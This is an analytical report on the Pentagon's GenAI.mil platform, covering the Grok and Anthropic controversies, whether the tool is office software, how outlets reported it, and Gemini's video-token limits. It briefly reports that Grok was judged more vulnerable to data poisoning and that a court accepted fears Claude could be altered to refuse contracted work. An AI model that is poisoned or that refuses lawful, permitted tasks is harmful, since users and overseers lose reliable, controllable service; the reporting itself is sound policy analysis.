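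Hegseth responded at Starbase by redefining responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He dismissed the earlier approach as "equitable AI" and social justice. His definition sets a real standard, and the laws of war are demanding, but the law does not forbid some of the uses that worry critics most. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, pointed out in a 6 July letter that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. She asked Hegseth whether he planned to change the directive.

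### The senators' questions about Grok

Grok was a difficult test for the policy. Days before the speech, it had caused an international outcry by generating sexualised images of real people without their consent, and in 2025 it had praised Hitler. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it. Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on 9 February 2026 to ask whether his staff had reviewed these incidents or compared Grok with other models before he announced the deal. They also asked how he would protect service members' data, and whether X, SpaceX or anyone else outside the department could see what personnel typed.

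Warren's (2026) letter of 15 March focused on security. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the information a model learns from. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had reportedly warned colleagues about Grok and then stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Warren asked what testing the department had done and what would stop Grok from contributing to targeting mistakes.

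These concerns are serious even by Hegseth's own standard. He had said he would judge models by whether they were "factually accurate" and relevant to the mission, and a model that repeats conspiracy theories or is easy to corrupt may fail that standard on accuracy alone.

The Pentagon did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Grok in January. In her July letter, Warren complained that it still refused to tell Congress or the public anything about its AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. The department's public defence was more general. In May, it said that having several suppliers, including SpaceX, would keep it from depending on any one of them.

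### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth told the Starbase audience that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He did not name a company, but within weeks he was in a dispute with Anthropic. Its model Claude was already running on classified networks as part of the toolkit for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and managing targets.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred Claude from lethal autonomous warfare and from mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the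 government exclude a product from its systems. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and Michael told Bloomberg that the lawsuit would not change the decision (*Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal*, 2026). In May he said on CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

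The courts have disagreed with each other, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. Michael replied that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

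In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, in the case under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is the department's best argument, since a commander cannot rely on software that might refuse an order because its maker objects.

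Claude was already part of a targeting system, so "won't allow you to fight wars" describes it poorly. Anthropic had ruled out two uses, and it and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a supplier may set such limits at all. The dispute also shows a drawback of relying on commercial models. The Pentagon got Claude quickly because a private company had built it, but that company set conditions on its use, and replacing the model took time. Michael said in June that the move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

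Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that its ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

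## The case that GenAI.mil is office software

In the first weeks after the launch, several journalists concluded that GenAI.mil was a workplace chatbot described in the language of combat. Google's description of it and the way Hegseth categorized the Pentagon's AI projects both support that conclusion. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which are far removed from any use Google advertised for GenAI.mil.

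### How Google described its product

In its launch statement, Google Cloud wrote that Gemini for Government would support agencies' "unclassified business processes". The uses it listed included summarising handbooks, drafting checklists, bringing new staff on board, automating redundant administrative tasks and speeding up contracting. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said personnel would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". The word "productivity" appears five times in the statement, and "combat", "battlefield" and "weapon" do not appear.

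Google's mentions of "real-time decision-making" and risk assessments "for operational planning" suggest uses beyond office work. A risk assessment can bear on a combat mission, although military units also write them for routine training. Google also had a commercial reason to describe the software mildly, since it sells similar AI to ordinary companies. Even so, Google built the software, and its list of tasks is more specific than anything in the Pentagon's release.

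The Pentagon described ChatGPT in much the same way when it added the product to GenAI.mil in August 2026. In a release quoted by Lopez, the department recommended it for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration.

By then Google was using the language of both combat and office work. *How AI Is Freeing Warfighters To Focus on the Mission* (2026), an article it sponsored on the website of AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes Hegseth near the start calling AI "a lethality multiplier". It then discusses slide decks, performance reports and awards packages.

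### The "enterprise" label

Hegseth's January strategy grouped projects under three headings, warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise", and put GenAI.mil under the third. The Department of War's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises three benefits in the same order: stronger "battlefield decision-making", faster conversion of intelligence data, and modernised "daily workflows". If each benefit belongs to one heading, as the order suggests, the Pentagon expected GenAI.mil to improve daily work and other projects to improve decisions in battle.

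The "office software" label is less informative about what people may do with the platform, since a headquarters can write an invasion order on an ordinary word processor. The Department of War also did not intend GenAI.mil to stay unclassified. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, Emil Michael's deputy, repeated in September 2026 that frontier models would spread to the secret and top secret networks. On those networks, the same kind of chat window could hold intelligence reports and war plans.

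The "enterprise" label is therefore good evidence of what the platform was at launch, but weaker evidence of what it may become. Nine months later, Harper still described its tools as helping with "back-office functions and other tasks".

### What the critics argued

404 Media summed up the case as "Office work, basically." It cited Hegseth's own list of uses and the fact that the site could not hold classified data. This evidence is sound for research and formatting documents, but weaker for video and image analysis, which could include surveillance footage. 404 Media also wrote that Hegseth "talked about spreadsheets", but the sentence it quoted does not mention them. Its remarks about his "posturing" and his pronouncements on "the future of killing people" convey contempt but add no evidence.

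Gizmodo, which misattributed the battlefield line to Hegseth, joked that staff would use the tool mainly to draft emails, "at least out of the gate". Google's list of uses supports the broad prediction of office work, but not the specific one about email. Gizmodo also reported that Michael hoped the tool would be used for intelligence analysis and simulated conflicts. Those hopes are the main objection to the prediction, though "out of the gate" allows for such uses later.

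The defence industry magazine Defense and Munitions (2026) reached a similar view without the mockery. Its editorial quoted the battlefield sentence in full, then said it appeared that, for now, AI "will only be used in clerical and office settings". It gave no source for this, and its list of the platform's functions includes processing satellite images and checking computer code for security flaws, neither of which is clerical. The editorial also cited Terminator and RoboCop as warnings about where military AI could lead.

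Early users' reactions gave the critics some support. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some praised GenAI.mil as a tool for producing memos, PowerPoint slides and award packages, while others doubted that it was a "military force multiplier".

Like Hegseth, the Army has described office work in combat terms. In April 2026 it published Moore (2026), *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, about a division's staff using AI in its "daily workflow" to raise productivity and readiness.

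### Agent Designer

On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil, a tool that lets staff build their own AI assistants, or agents, without writing code. Users describe the job in plain language and upload any reference documents. They can then reuse the assistant or share it with colleagues.

Google presented GenAI.mil as a tool for paperwork. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, recommended it for "repetitive, multi-step administrative tasks". His examples were notes to read before a meeting, action items from a team call, employee award submissions and checklists for large projects.

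Michael's office chose more military examples, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). Operators could generate after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and analysts could turn sensitive but unclassified images into memos. The office promised uses "from logistics to strategy", but named "increased efficiency" as the benefit.

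Staff then built agents that went a little beyond Google's examples. An unnamed official said some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports and "staff estimates", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A staff estimate sets out what an operation would require, and a commander may rely on it when choosing a plan, so a mistake in one could do more harm than a mistake in an award nomination. A person is supposed to review each draft, and the agents handle only unclassified work.

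The agents were also less independent than their name suggests. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the military agency for personnel recovery, tested the tool for DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He built an agent that wrote a news briefing every morning but could not email it to him or his team. The agent could use public sources and files he uploaded, but it had no access to the department's email or internal document stores. Schaeffer called it a step in the right direction but "not yet the autonomous staff officer" that many had hoped for.

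Google may have removed some of these limits since. In the company's sponsored article, Jonathan Hudgins, a Google manager and Air Force reserve officer, still described the agents he saw as generally low-risk and administrative. Michael said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that he planned to extend the agents to classified and top secret networks, but started with unclassified ones because most users were there. Agent Designer has so far brought GenAI.mil's paperwork closer to military operations, but the software remains mainly a drafting aid.

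### A supply plan, worked through

Suppose an Army logistics officer has three days before her brigade moves. She has to write the part of its orders that covers fuel, food, ammunition and repairs for three battalions. She uploads an unclassified planning guide and a list of vehicles, adds how much fuel each type burns, and asks Gemini for a draft in the Army's format.

The chatbot can arrange the document, add up the fuel and point out missing information. But a supply plan also depends on facts that change by the hour. A March 2024 Breaking Defense report on a military experiment with similar software listed some of them: who has the supplies, which vehicles can carry them, and whether the roads and bridges are still intact.

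In that experiment, one team of supply officers used AI and another worked as usual, and the assessors did not know which was which. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiment, said the AI was proving valuable "for certain use cases", though the article gives no scores. The software worked alongside a "data mesh", a set of links that let commands see one another's live records.

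GenAI.mil opened without such links. Rugge and Schaeffer's *A first look at GenAI.mil* praised it for staff work but found that it could not connect to mission planning software or logistics trackers. Google later added a way to connect other programs, but Schaeffer said it often failed. Our officer would probably have to copy in the stock figures herself. In a real operation, much of that information would be classified and therefore barred from the site.

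If the brigade is driving to a training area at home, planning the move is administrative work. The tool is worth using if it saves her more time than she spends checking its draft, and a haulage company could use it the same way.

If the brigade is going to fight, the same draft could be indirect support to combat. Tilley (2024) notes in *Smart Logistics* that the Army counts sustainment, the work of keeping a force supplied, as a "warfighting function", so the "enterprise" label doesn't rule this out. But this depends on the time saved reaching the troops. Army staffs aim to use a third of the time before an operation and leave the rest to the units below them. With 72 hours available, the brigade would use 24 and leave 48 for its battalions.

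If Gemini cuts the officer's drafting from six hours to two, the battalions might receive their orders four hours earlier. But the order cannot go out until every part is ready, so it would arrive no earlier if her colleagues still needed the full 24 hours for the plan of attack. She could still use the spare hours to check routes or find a second source of fuel, which would also help the brigade.

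Calling the plan a battlefield advantage requires comparing the brigade with its enemy. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), General Randall Reed, who heads the military's Transportation Command, said he wanted AI to randomise supply routes under "constant ambush" and poor communications, so that American forces could "out-deliver the adversary". Software for that job needs current data and has to keep working when the enemy jams the network. It also has to withstand false information, since Reed warned that an enemy could manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". A chatbot on an unclassified office network, working from figures that someone typed in, falls well short of these requirements.

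Reed's command did use AI during the Iran war that began in February 2026, but its tools ran on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, which also takes in live data on ships and aircraft. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical specialists sat beside the command's operators and built about 33 apps in two weeks. One app summarized the past day's movements and late deliveries for Reed in about 15 seconds, which had previously required hours of work by four or five people, but that figure doesn't measure whether cargo arrived faster.

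An intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division also built its AI tools in Maven, its leaders told DefenseScoop. They said the tools reduced staff work and made it easier to meet the division's requirement to deploy anywhere within 18 hours. Both units chose Maven for work closely tied to operations, though two units are too few to show a general pattern.

### Why office work can still matter in war

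Armies depend on office work, which weakens the critics' case. A battalion cannot carry out an order until its headquarters has finished writing it. Hudgins estimated that administration takes two to three hours of a service member's day, and Google argued in its article that people could spend that time preparing a sortie or repairing equipment.

Better evidence comes from three Army captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, whose account for West Point's Modern War Institute describes a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They served on the staff of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division that used several AI tools during the exercise. In one case, an officer talked through a defensive plan at a map for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order.

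The staff finished three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains considered much faster than most brigades in such exercises. They also sent an initial warning to the battalions within an hour of receiving their own instructions. Officers still devised the plan, and the captains thought the main benefit was more time for the commander and staff to think.

The tools also invented names for control measures (the lines and points that coordinate units on a map), gave units the wrong designations, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The staff caught these errors in training, but the captains warned that in combat any one of them could keep units from meeting as planned or lead troops to fire on their own side.

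The exercise is good evidence that AI can speed up writing orders, and that being used for "office work" is a poor reason to dismiss a military tool. It is weaker evidence about GenAI.mil, because the captains did not name the platform among their tools. They also had no second brigade without AI for comparison, and their network was unclassified and reliable. An enemy would try to cut the connection that a commercial cloud model depends on.

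The Pentagon has made a similar claim for GenAI.mil. Members of its task force worked inside the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps to cut workflows "from days to minutes", according to ExecutiveGov. The military value of that depends on which workflows they were and what the staff did with the time saved.

Speed can also be wasted if the answers are wrong. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) warned the Army against both underusing the technology and believing exaggerated promises about it. They found that Donovan, a different AI system, was weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography, both of which are necessary for supply planning. Newer models calculate much better, but they still need correct figures to work from.

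Even a real gain in speed might not put the United States ahead. The captains saw an advantage at Fort Polk, but they pointed out that Russian and Chinese staffs have similar paperwork and that the advantage would disappear if those armies learned to use AI faster or better.

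## How news outlets described AI in future war

NewsNation, an American cable news channel, also focused on faster orders in *Inside the AI transformation making the Army more lethal*, reported from Fort Carson, Colorado. The report covers an Army exercise called Ivy Sting 3 and never mentions GenAI.mil. It is easy to confuse with coverage of GenAI.mil's launch because the exercise took place in the same week of December 2025 and the Army, like Hegseth, promised a "more lethal" force. Over the next few months, news outlets differed in which system they described, whom they quoted, what they expected AI to do in war and which doubts they reported.

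### Ivy Sting 3 and the Army's NGC2

NewsNation said that future warfare means "an increasing reliance on AI". It reported that strike orders that used to take hours or even days "can now take just ...", and that many ordinary soldiers would therefore spend more time facing computer screens than enemy fighters. It quoted three people, all in the Army: Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who helps oversee the new system; Major General Pat Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, which is testing it; and Lieutenant Aidan O'Dowd, who was pleased to be among its first users.

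NewsNation did not date the report, but it most likely appeared in December 2025. A photograph by Cruz (2025), in *Ivy Sting III*, shows soldiers preparing armoured vehicles for the exercise on 9 December, the day GenAI.mil opened, and an Army video shows the exercise continuing two days later. NewsNation called it the "latest round" of training, and the next round began on 2 February 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *4ID conducts fourth iteration of Ivy Sting* (2026). The Army met its 2025 recruiting goal in June, which NewsNation described as six months earlier.

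The system under test was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new software for sharing battlefield data and directing fire. Ellis described it to AFCEA as having four layers. Radios are at the bottom. Above them, an integration layer combines separate streams of data and feeds them to a data layer, and the applications soldiers use are at the top. One application at Ivy Sting 3 was the Artillery Execution Suite, part of the software meant to improve communication and decisions in large-scale combat, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Rey told NewsNation that the Army needs AI to pull together all the data it produces every day.

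GenAI.mil opened without such data feeds, so a claim about strike orders makes sense for NGC2 but would have been wrong for the chatbot.

Even for NGC2, "minutes or seconds" is hard to assess. Software can pass a target's position from a drone operator to a gun crew almost at once, much faster than using the rulers and paper maps NewsNation mentioned. But somebody also has to confirm that the target is an enemy, check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, and approve the strike. NewsNation did not say which of these steps had become faster, give any measurements, or attribute the figure to any of the officers. Its prediction about screens doesn't follow, because a division with a faster headquarters still needs infantry to take and hold ground.

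The conditions at Fort Carson were also easier than those of a war. On 10 December, an artillery battalion carried out a "dry fire" exercise, in which crews go through the firing drill without shooting, though earlier rounds of Ivy Sting had included live fire. *Ivy Sting III* (Nguyen, 2025), filmed for the division, shows the next day's tests of how scattered command posts stay in contact. Two months later, the division was still working to expand testing from one battalion to the whole division, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). By then it had also practised overcoming jammers, which block radio signals. NewsNation's phrase "can now" referred to a prototype that was still being tested.

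The Army had planned to introduce NGC2 gradually, adding some hardware and software at each exercise until the division could fight with it in place of its old systems at a large experiment in summer 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’*. That experiment took place at Fort Irwin, California, in July. Army leaders concluded that NGC2 was "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. This is the buyer's own judgement, but it rests on a much larger test than Ivy Sting 3.

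The Washington Times (2025), a conservative daily reporting from the same base that week, gave readers more reason for caution. Its article of 12 December also relied on military and industry leaders, who called the new communications network critical to keeping American forces ahead. But it named the contractor, Anduril, recalled defence companies' long history of promising much and failing to deliver, and reported that Congress was moving to hold back half of NGC2's funding. NewsNation mentioned that the Army was working on the problem of enemy jamming, but did not mention the contractor or the funding.

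In a second article on 17 December, The Washington Times (2025) explained the Army's urgency. The secretary of the Army, Daniel Driscoll, and its top general had written to soldiers in May that updating the Army's fighting systems was a "requirement for survival". NewsNation made the same point by quoting Ellis, who drew on the war in Ukraine and expected future fights to be "really, really fast".

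### Conservative outlets on the launch

Fox Business broke the news of GenAI.mil in an exclusive based on a video made by the department, which Hegseth posted on X the same day. Fox News's AI newsletter then reused Fox Business's sentence about a platform designed to "revolutioniz[e] the way we win". Neither version of the sentence explains how a chatbot would do that.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service linked to the conservative Daily Caller, credited Fox with the first report and quoted Hegseth and Michael at length. It asked the Pentagon for comment but was only referred to the press release. The service calls itself nonpartisan and offers its articles free to any publisher with a large audience, so its wording reaches many readers. The Western Journal's *Pete Hegseth Announces New Military Platform*, for example, has almost the same text, so the two articles amount to one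 piece of reporting.

The Blaze published an article a day later and also relied on Hegseth and Michael. It described the launch as "an upgrade to the military's use of artificial intelligence" and as fulfilling the White House's AI Action Plan. It hinted at a technical weakness only in a sentence about Gemini's measures to reduce hallucinations, and that sentence also repeated the claim that the product is a "force multiplier".

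Neither of these articles includes the sentence about the digital battlefield or the three uses that Hegseth listed in his video. Their readers learned that "every American warrior" now had the world's most powerful AI models, but not what a warrior might do with them. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth announces Google AI program to deliver on Trump’s ‘mandate’* did include the list, so not all conservative coverage omitted it.

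The Daily Caller News Foundation came closest to describing an everyday benefit when it quoted Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council. Hassett had told CNBC in November that AI was making workers so productive that firms did not necessarily have to hire new graduates. He was talking about civilian employers, and his remark fits the view of GenAI.mil as office software better than it fits the article's headline about the future of warfare.

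Axios asked the Pentagon what new capabilities its staff would gain and got no immediate answer. Repeated searches for Newsmax's own coverage of GenAI.mil found no page to compare with the other outlets' reports.

Not all conservative writers welcomed the launch. In *Pentagon Integrates Google’s Gemini Into New Military AI Platform*, written for the right-wing magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2025) objected to the choice of Google as supplier. She called it one of Silicon Valley's "most controversial firms" and cited years of criticism over censorship, surveillance and its national security contracts. She listed Google among the companies on which the military now depends: Anduril for drones and surveillance towers, Amazon and Microsoft for storing classified data, SpaceX for satellite links, and Palantir for intelligence and planning software. She saw Google as providing a "generative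 decision-support layer" that reaches the earliest stages of military judgment.

That description of GenAI.mil in December 2025 goes too far, although a chatbot that helps draft staff papers does have some influence on the commander who reads them. Kyrylenko accepted the Pentagon's view that the launch would change how America fights, so she found it alarming.

By the end of January, chatbots had also drawn some criticism as weapons of war. The Washington Times (2026) reported in its security newsletter that the Pentagon needed to move beyond its current use of large language models to "agentic warfare", in which people and AI agents work together to make decisions faster. The idea came from a report by Scale AI, a technology company, which argued that better jets, missiles or drone swarms alone would not provide a real advantage. Scale AI sells AI to the military and stands to gain if the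 Pentagon agrees. Its doubts about language models are worth considering, but an independent expert would have been a better source for them.

### Antiwar and progressive outlets

Antiwar.com, a website that opposes American military interventions, quoted more of the Pentagon's wording than the Daily Caller News Foundation or The Blaze did. In *Hegseth Says AI Is the 'Future of American Warfare'*, DeCamp quoted Hegseth's three uses in full, along with the sentence about the digital battlefield, which he correctly credited to the press release. Like the conservative outlets' articles, his quoted no users of the system or outside experts.

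DeCamp then cited reports in +972 Magazine that Israel had used AI to choose targets in Gaza, in what he called a genocidal war. One program, "Where's Daddy", tracked people Israel wanted to kill so that its forces could bomb them once they had entered their family homes. The strikes killed many women and children. DeCamp connected this to GenAI.mil through Google, which had provided AI tools to Israel's defence ministry and armed forces in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir had also supplied Israel with AI tools.

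The order of the paragraphs makes the connection look stronger than it is. DeCamp acknowledged that it was unclear which company's technology the targeting programs used. He gave no evidence that Gemini on GenAI.mil could track anyone, and "Where's Daddy" depended on surveillance of particular people, which an unclassified chatbot for Pentagon staff did not have. The history is still relevant to what Google might agree to later, because a company that has supplied one military during a war may well supply another, and Hegseth intended to put commercial models on classified networks as well.

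The progressive site Common Dreams also began with a current military operation, the American strikes on boats in the Caribbean whose crews the government accused of smuggling drugs. Its article *Hegseth Says Pentagon Project Will Put Artificial Intelligence* notes that critics accused Hegseth of treating the strikes, in one columnist's words, "like it's a video game". Nothing suggests that GenAI.mil had any part in the strikes, so the comparison is about Hegseth's character rather than the software.

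Common Dreams found important evidence on the new website, which described the project's "end state" as a joint force with generative AI built "into every aspect of operations". In military English, "operations" normally includes combat, so this is a more direct statement of military ambition than the press release's line about a culture change. The website's readers were the Pentagon's own staff, which suggests that the warlike language was not only for publicity. Still, an end state is a goal, and the site did not claim that the Pentagon had reached it.

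The left-leaning news site Raw Story made the most dramatic claim in *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon*, reporting that the new tool would help the Pentagon "identify and engage military targets". It based this on an unnamed Pentagon source and a leaked memo that the journalist Jessica Burbank had obtained and reported on with Drop Site News.

The memo was the one Hegseth had emailed to the whole workforce, and it doesn't mention targets, so the claim about targeting depends on the unnamed source. That person may have known of plans for other networks, but choosing targets normally requires secret intelligence, which GenAI.mil could not hold at its launch. Raw Story's description would have fit Maven or, in part, NGC2.

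Magazine writers had better grounds for discussing combat after Hegseth published his AI strategy in January, because it included projects for drones, simulated combat and the "kill chain" that the Pentagon itself linked to war. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, criticized an "AI arms race" and described the strategy's seven leading projects as a way to push AI into fighting, intelligence and business practices within months. Because it covered the whole strategy, it did not have to rely on a chatbot to support its argument.

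### Foreign reports

The foreign reports on the December launch range from close summary to open mockery. *Pentagon launches new AI platform, brings Google's Gemini to the military*, from the European video game site Gamereactor, lists the models' uses as "research, analysis and administrative tasks". It is clearer about practical uses than the two conservative American articles, although, like them, it repeats Hegseth's line about the future of warfare.

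The German technology site The Decoder treated the launch mainly as a matter of buying software and getting employees to use it. *Pentagon debuts GenAI.mil platform with Google while eyeing rival models* credits the American site DefenseScoop for its account and emphasises that tools from other companies would follow. It uses the phrase "AI-driven culture change", which the Pentagon had attached to a digital battlefield, but connects it to closing the gaps in technology adoption of the previous five years.

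*U.S. Launches Own Military AI With Google Gemini*, published by the European defence trade site Army Recognition, described a push to spread AI "from staff tasks to operational decision support". The Pentagon did want both, but at the time Google had advertised only the staff tasks in any detail.

Australia's Cyber Daily wrote sarcastically that, according to Michael, the platform was part of America's "God-given right" to dominate "lesser nations", and then printed his statement. Michael's line about Manifest Destiny did not mention God or other nations. The sarcasm makes a fair historical point, because Americans used Manifest Destiny to justify taking land from other peoples, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a paraphrase.

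In January 2026 foreign attention moved to Hegseth's speech at SpaceX and to Grok. Many American readers got the news from an Associated Press story, which Newsday and Michigan Public carried. It described the plan as part of a push to feed as much military data as possible into AI, and by the third paragraph it had mentioned the main objection, the outcry over Grok's sexualised images.

Business Today's *The Stakes Could Not Be Higher* (2026), a short text published with a video on the Indian business magazine's site on 13 January, omitted the objection. TMTPost's *Musk's AI Tool Grok to be Integrated into Pentagon Networks* (2026), which the Chinese technology and business site published in English a day later, included it. IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* also raised questions about Musk's business with the government. *GenAI.mil*, from the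 Pakistani broadcaster Geo News, covered the platform rather than the speech. The article is undated, but it reports that five of the six military branches were using the platform, which places it in February or March 2026.

| Outlet | System described | People quoted or paraphrased | What AI would do in war | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today | Grok on military networks | Hegseth and Musk | Help the side that innovates fastest to win | None |
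| TMTPost | Grok, with a mention of GenAI.mil | Hegseth | Secure American dominance in military AI | Grok's sexual images |
| IBTimes UK | Grok and Gemini | Hegseth and Musk | Create an "AI-first" force "across all domains" | Grok's images, the timing of a SpaceX contract, the difficulty of reforming the Pentagon |
| Geo News | GenAI.mil | Hegseth, and users in general terms | Multiply the military's capabilities | Lack of training, risks to networks, mixed reviews |

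None of the four outlets quotes an independent expert. Business Today and TMTPost add little to what was already in American reports, and neither names a source besides the speech. Business Today's closing line, about the military and technology leaders working together "to maintain strategic dominance", is close to the Pentagon's language. TMTPost is more neutral and is the only one of the three reports on the speech to explain that GenAI.mil already existed and ran on Gemini.

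IBTimes UK took much of its account from Fox Business and Bloomberg but added its own questions about money. Three days before the speech, the Space Force had announced a $739 million contract for SpaceX to launch satellites, and SpaceX had received more than $22 billion in federal contracts since 2008. IBTimes UK wrote that the timing had "raised eyebrows" but did not name anyone who objected. The contract was for rocket launches and did not involve Grok, so the timing alone is not evidence of favouritism. The contracts are still useful context, because Hegseth announced a deal with one of Musk's companies at the headquarters of another that depends heavily on government money.

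The same article also predicted that Grok and Gemini would reach all classified and unclassified networks "this month". Hegseth had set that deadline only for Grok's arrival, and had said "very soon" for the classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk’s Grok for ‘AI exploitation’ in Pentagon* (2026) similarly changed the meaning of the Associated Press story. The Associated Press had written that Grok would "join" Google's software inside the Pentagon. The Examiner wrote that Grok would "collaborate" with it, which suggests that the two models would work together, but they are separate products on the same site.

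Capacity, a London trade publication, covered the same news from Texas in *Pentagon to weave Musk’s AI into military networks as UK probe looms* (2026). The headline included a British investigation of Grok, which gave British readers their own reason to be interested in the chatbot. This local angle made doubt about Grok the main story. The article also noted that the military networks included systems with sensitive defence data.

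Geo News probably based its article on one by the American technology site BGR, and introduced a mistake. Both articles cover the 1.1 million users, the five branches, drone footage, memos and presentations, and the doubts about a "military force multiplier" in nearly the same order. BGR passed on complaints about Gemini's use of stored Google search results. Geo News left out the complaints and said the system works this way "to provide error-free results", a stronger claim than even the Pentagon's promise of reliable outputs.

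BGR correctly reported that the launch pop-up made people fear a hack. In retelling the story, Geo News wrote instead that people feared the lack of training might compromise networks, which is a reasonable worry about a new chatbot but a different one. Geo News also called the launch discreet, which it hardly was, possibly because BGR's headline had called GenAI.mil a chatbot "you've probably never heard of".

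Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* is a more independent piece. The Saudi-owned magazine analysed the January strategy as the latest step in a centuries-long race for military technology, and it expected AI to help decide which states hold hard power this century. It said the Trump administration had ordered commanders to quickly put AI into almost everything they do. The Nation also covered the strategy as a whole rather than just the chatbot, but it criticised the race as a danger.

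A Russian report from after this period was plainer than most of the American coverage of the launch. On 31 August 2026, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported the arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in *Пентагон запустил "военный" ChatGPT для ускорения обработки документов* (2026), or "Pentagon launches 'military' ChatGPT to speed up document processing". The headline puts "military" in quotation marks, and the report specifies that the documents are unclassified. RIA Novosti was probably following the Pentagon, which had recommended ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork that day without repeating December's talk of a digital battlefield.

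## Can GenAI.mil analyse military video and images quickly?

Fast analysis of video or images was the closest to combat of the uses Hegseth listed at the launch, and the easiest to test. Gemini can describe an hour of video sooner than a person could watch it, so the claim is plausible for footage that staff are allowed to upload. But general-purpose models have done much worse at counting, finding and following small objects filmed from the air. The site also opened on an unclassified network, while video from military operations is usually classified.

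### How Gemini turns video into an answer

Gemini analyses video as a series of still pictures. By default, it takes one frame from each second of video, according to *Video understanding*, a Google guide for software developers. It then turns each frame into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. A token can be a word or part of a word in text, or a set of numbers that represents part of an image. The system also turns any sound into tokens and adds a timestamp every second.

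The model receives these tokens and the user's question, then writes its answer one token at a time, as it does for any other request. An analyst might therefore get a paragraph about what happens 12 minutes into a flight, but not a marked-up copy of the video. The model can write the coordinates of a box around an object, but other software has to draw the box.

### An hour of drone video

One hour of drone video, sampled once a second, gives 3,600 frames. Gemini 3 and 4 models use 70 tokens a frame by default and 280 at the high setting, according to Google's *Media resolution*. Google's *Gemini models* lists a limit of 1,048,576 tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in at once. Google listed that model as its most advanced shortly before GenAI.mil opened. AI Toolbox (2026) lists the same limit for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

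| Setting | Tokens per frame | Tokens for 3,600 frames | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70 | 252,000 | 24% |
| High | 280 | 1,008,000 | 96% |

An hour of video fits within the limit, but at the high setting it leaves little room for anything else. A soundtrack would add 25 tokens a second, or 90,000 for the hour, and push the total over the limit. Google's video guide uses slightly different figures (66 and 258 tokens a frame) and gives a maximum of about three hours by default or one hour at high resolution. A large surveillance drone can stay in the air for 20 hours. Even at the default setting, video of the whole flight would take about five million tokens, so someone would have to split it into parts and combine the answers.

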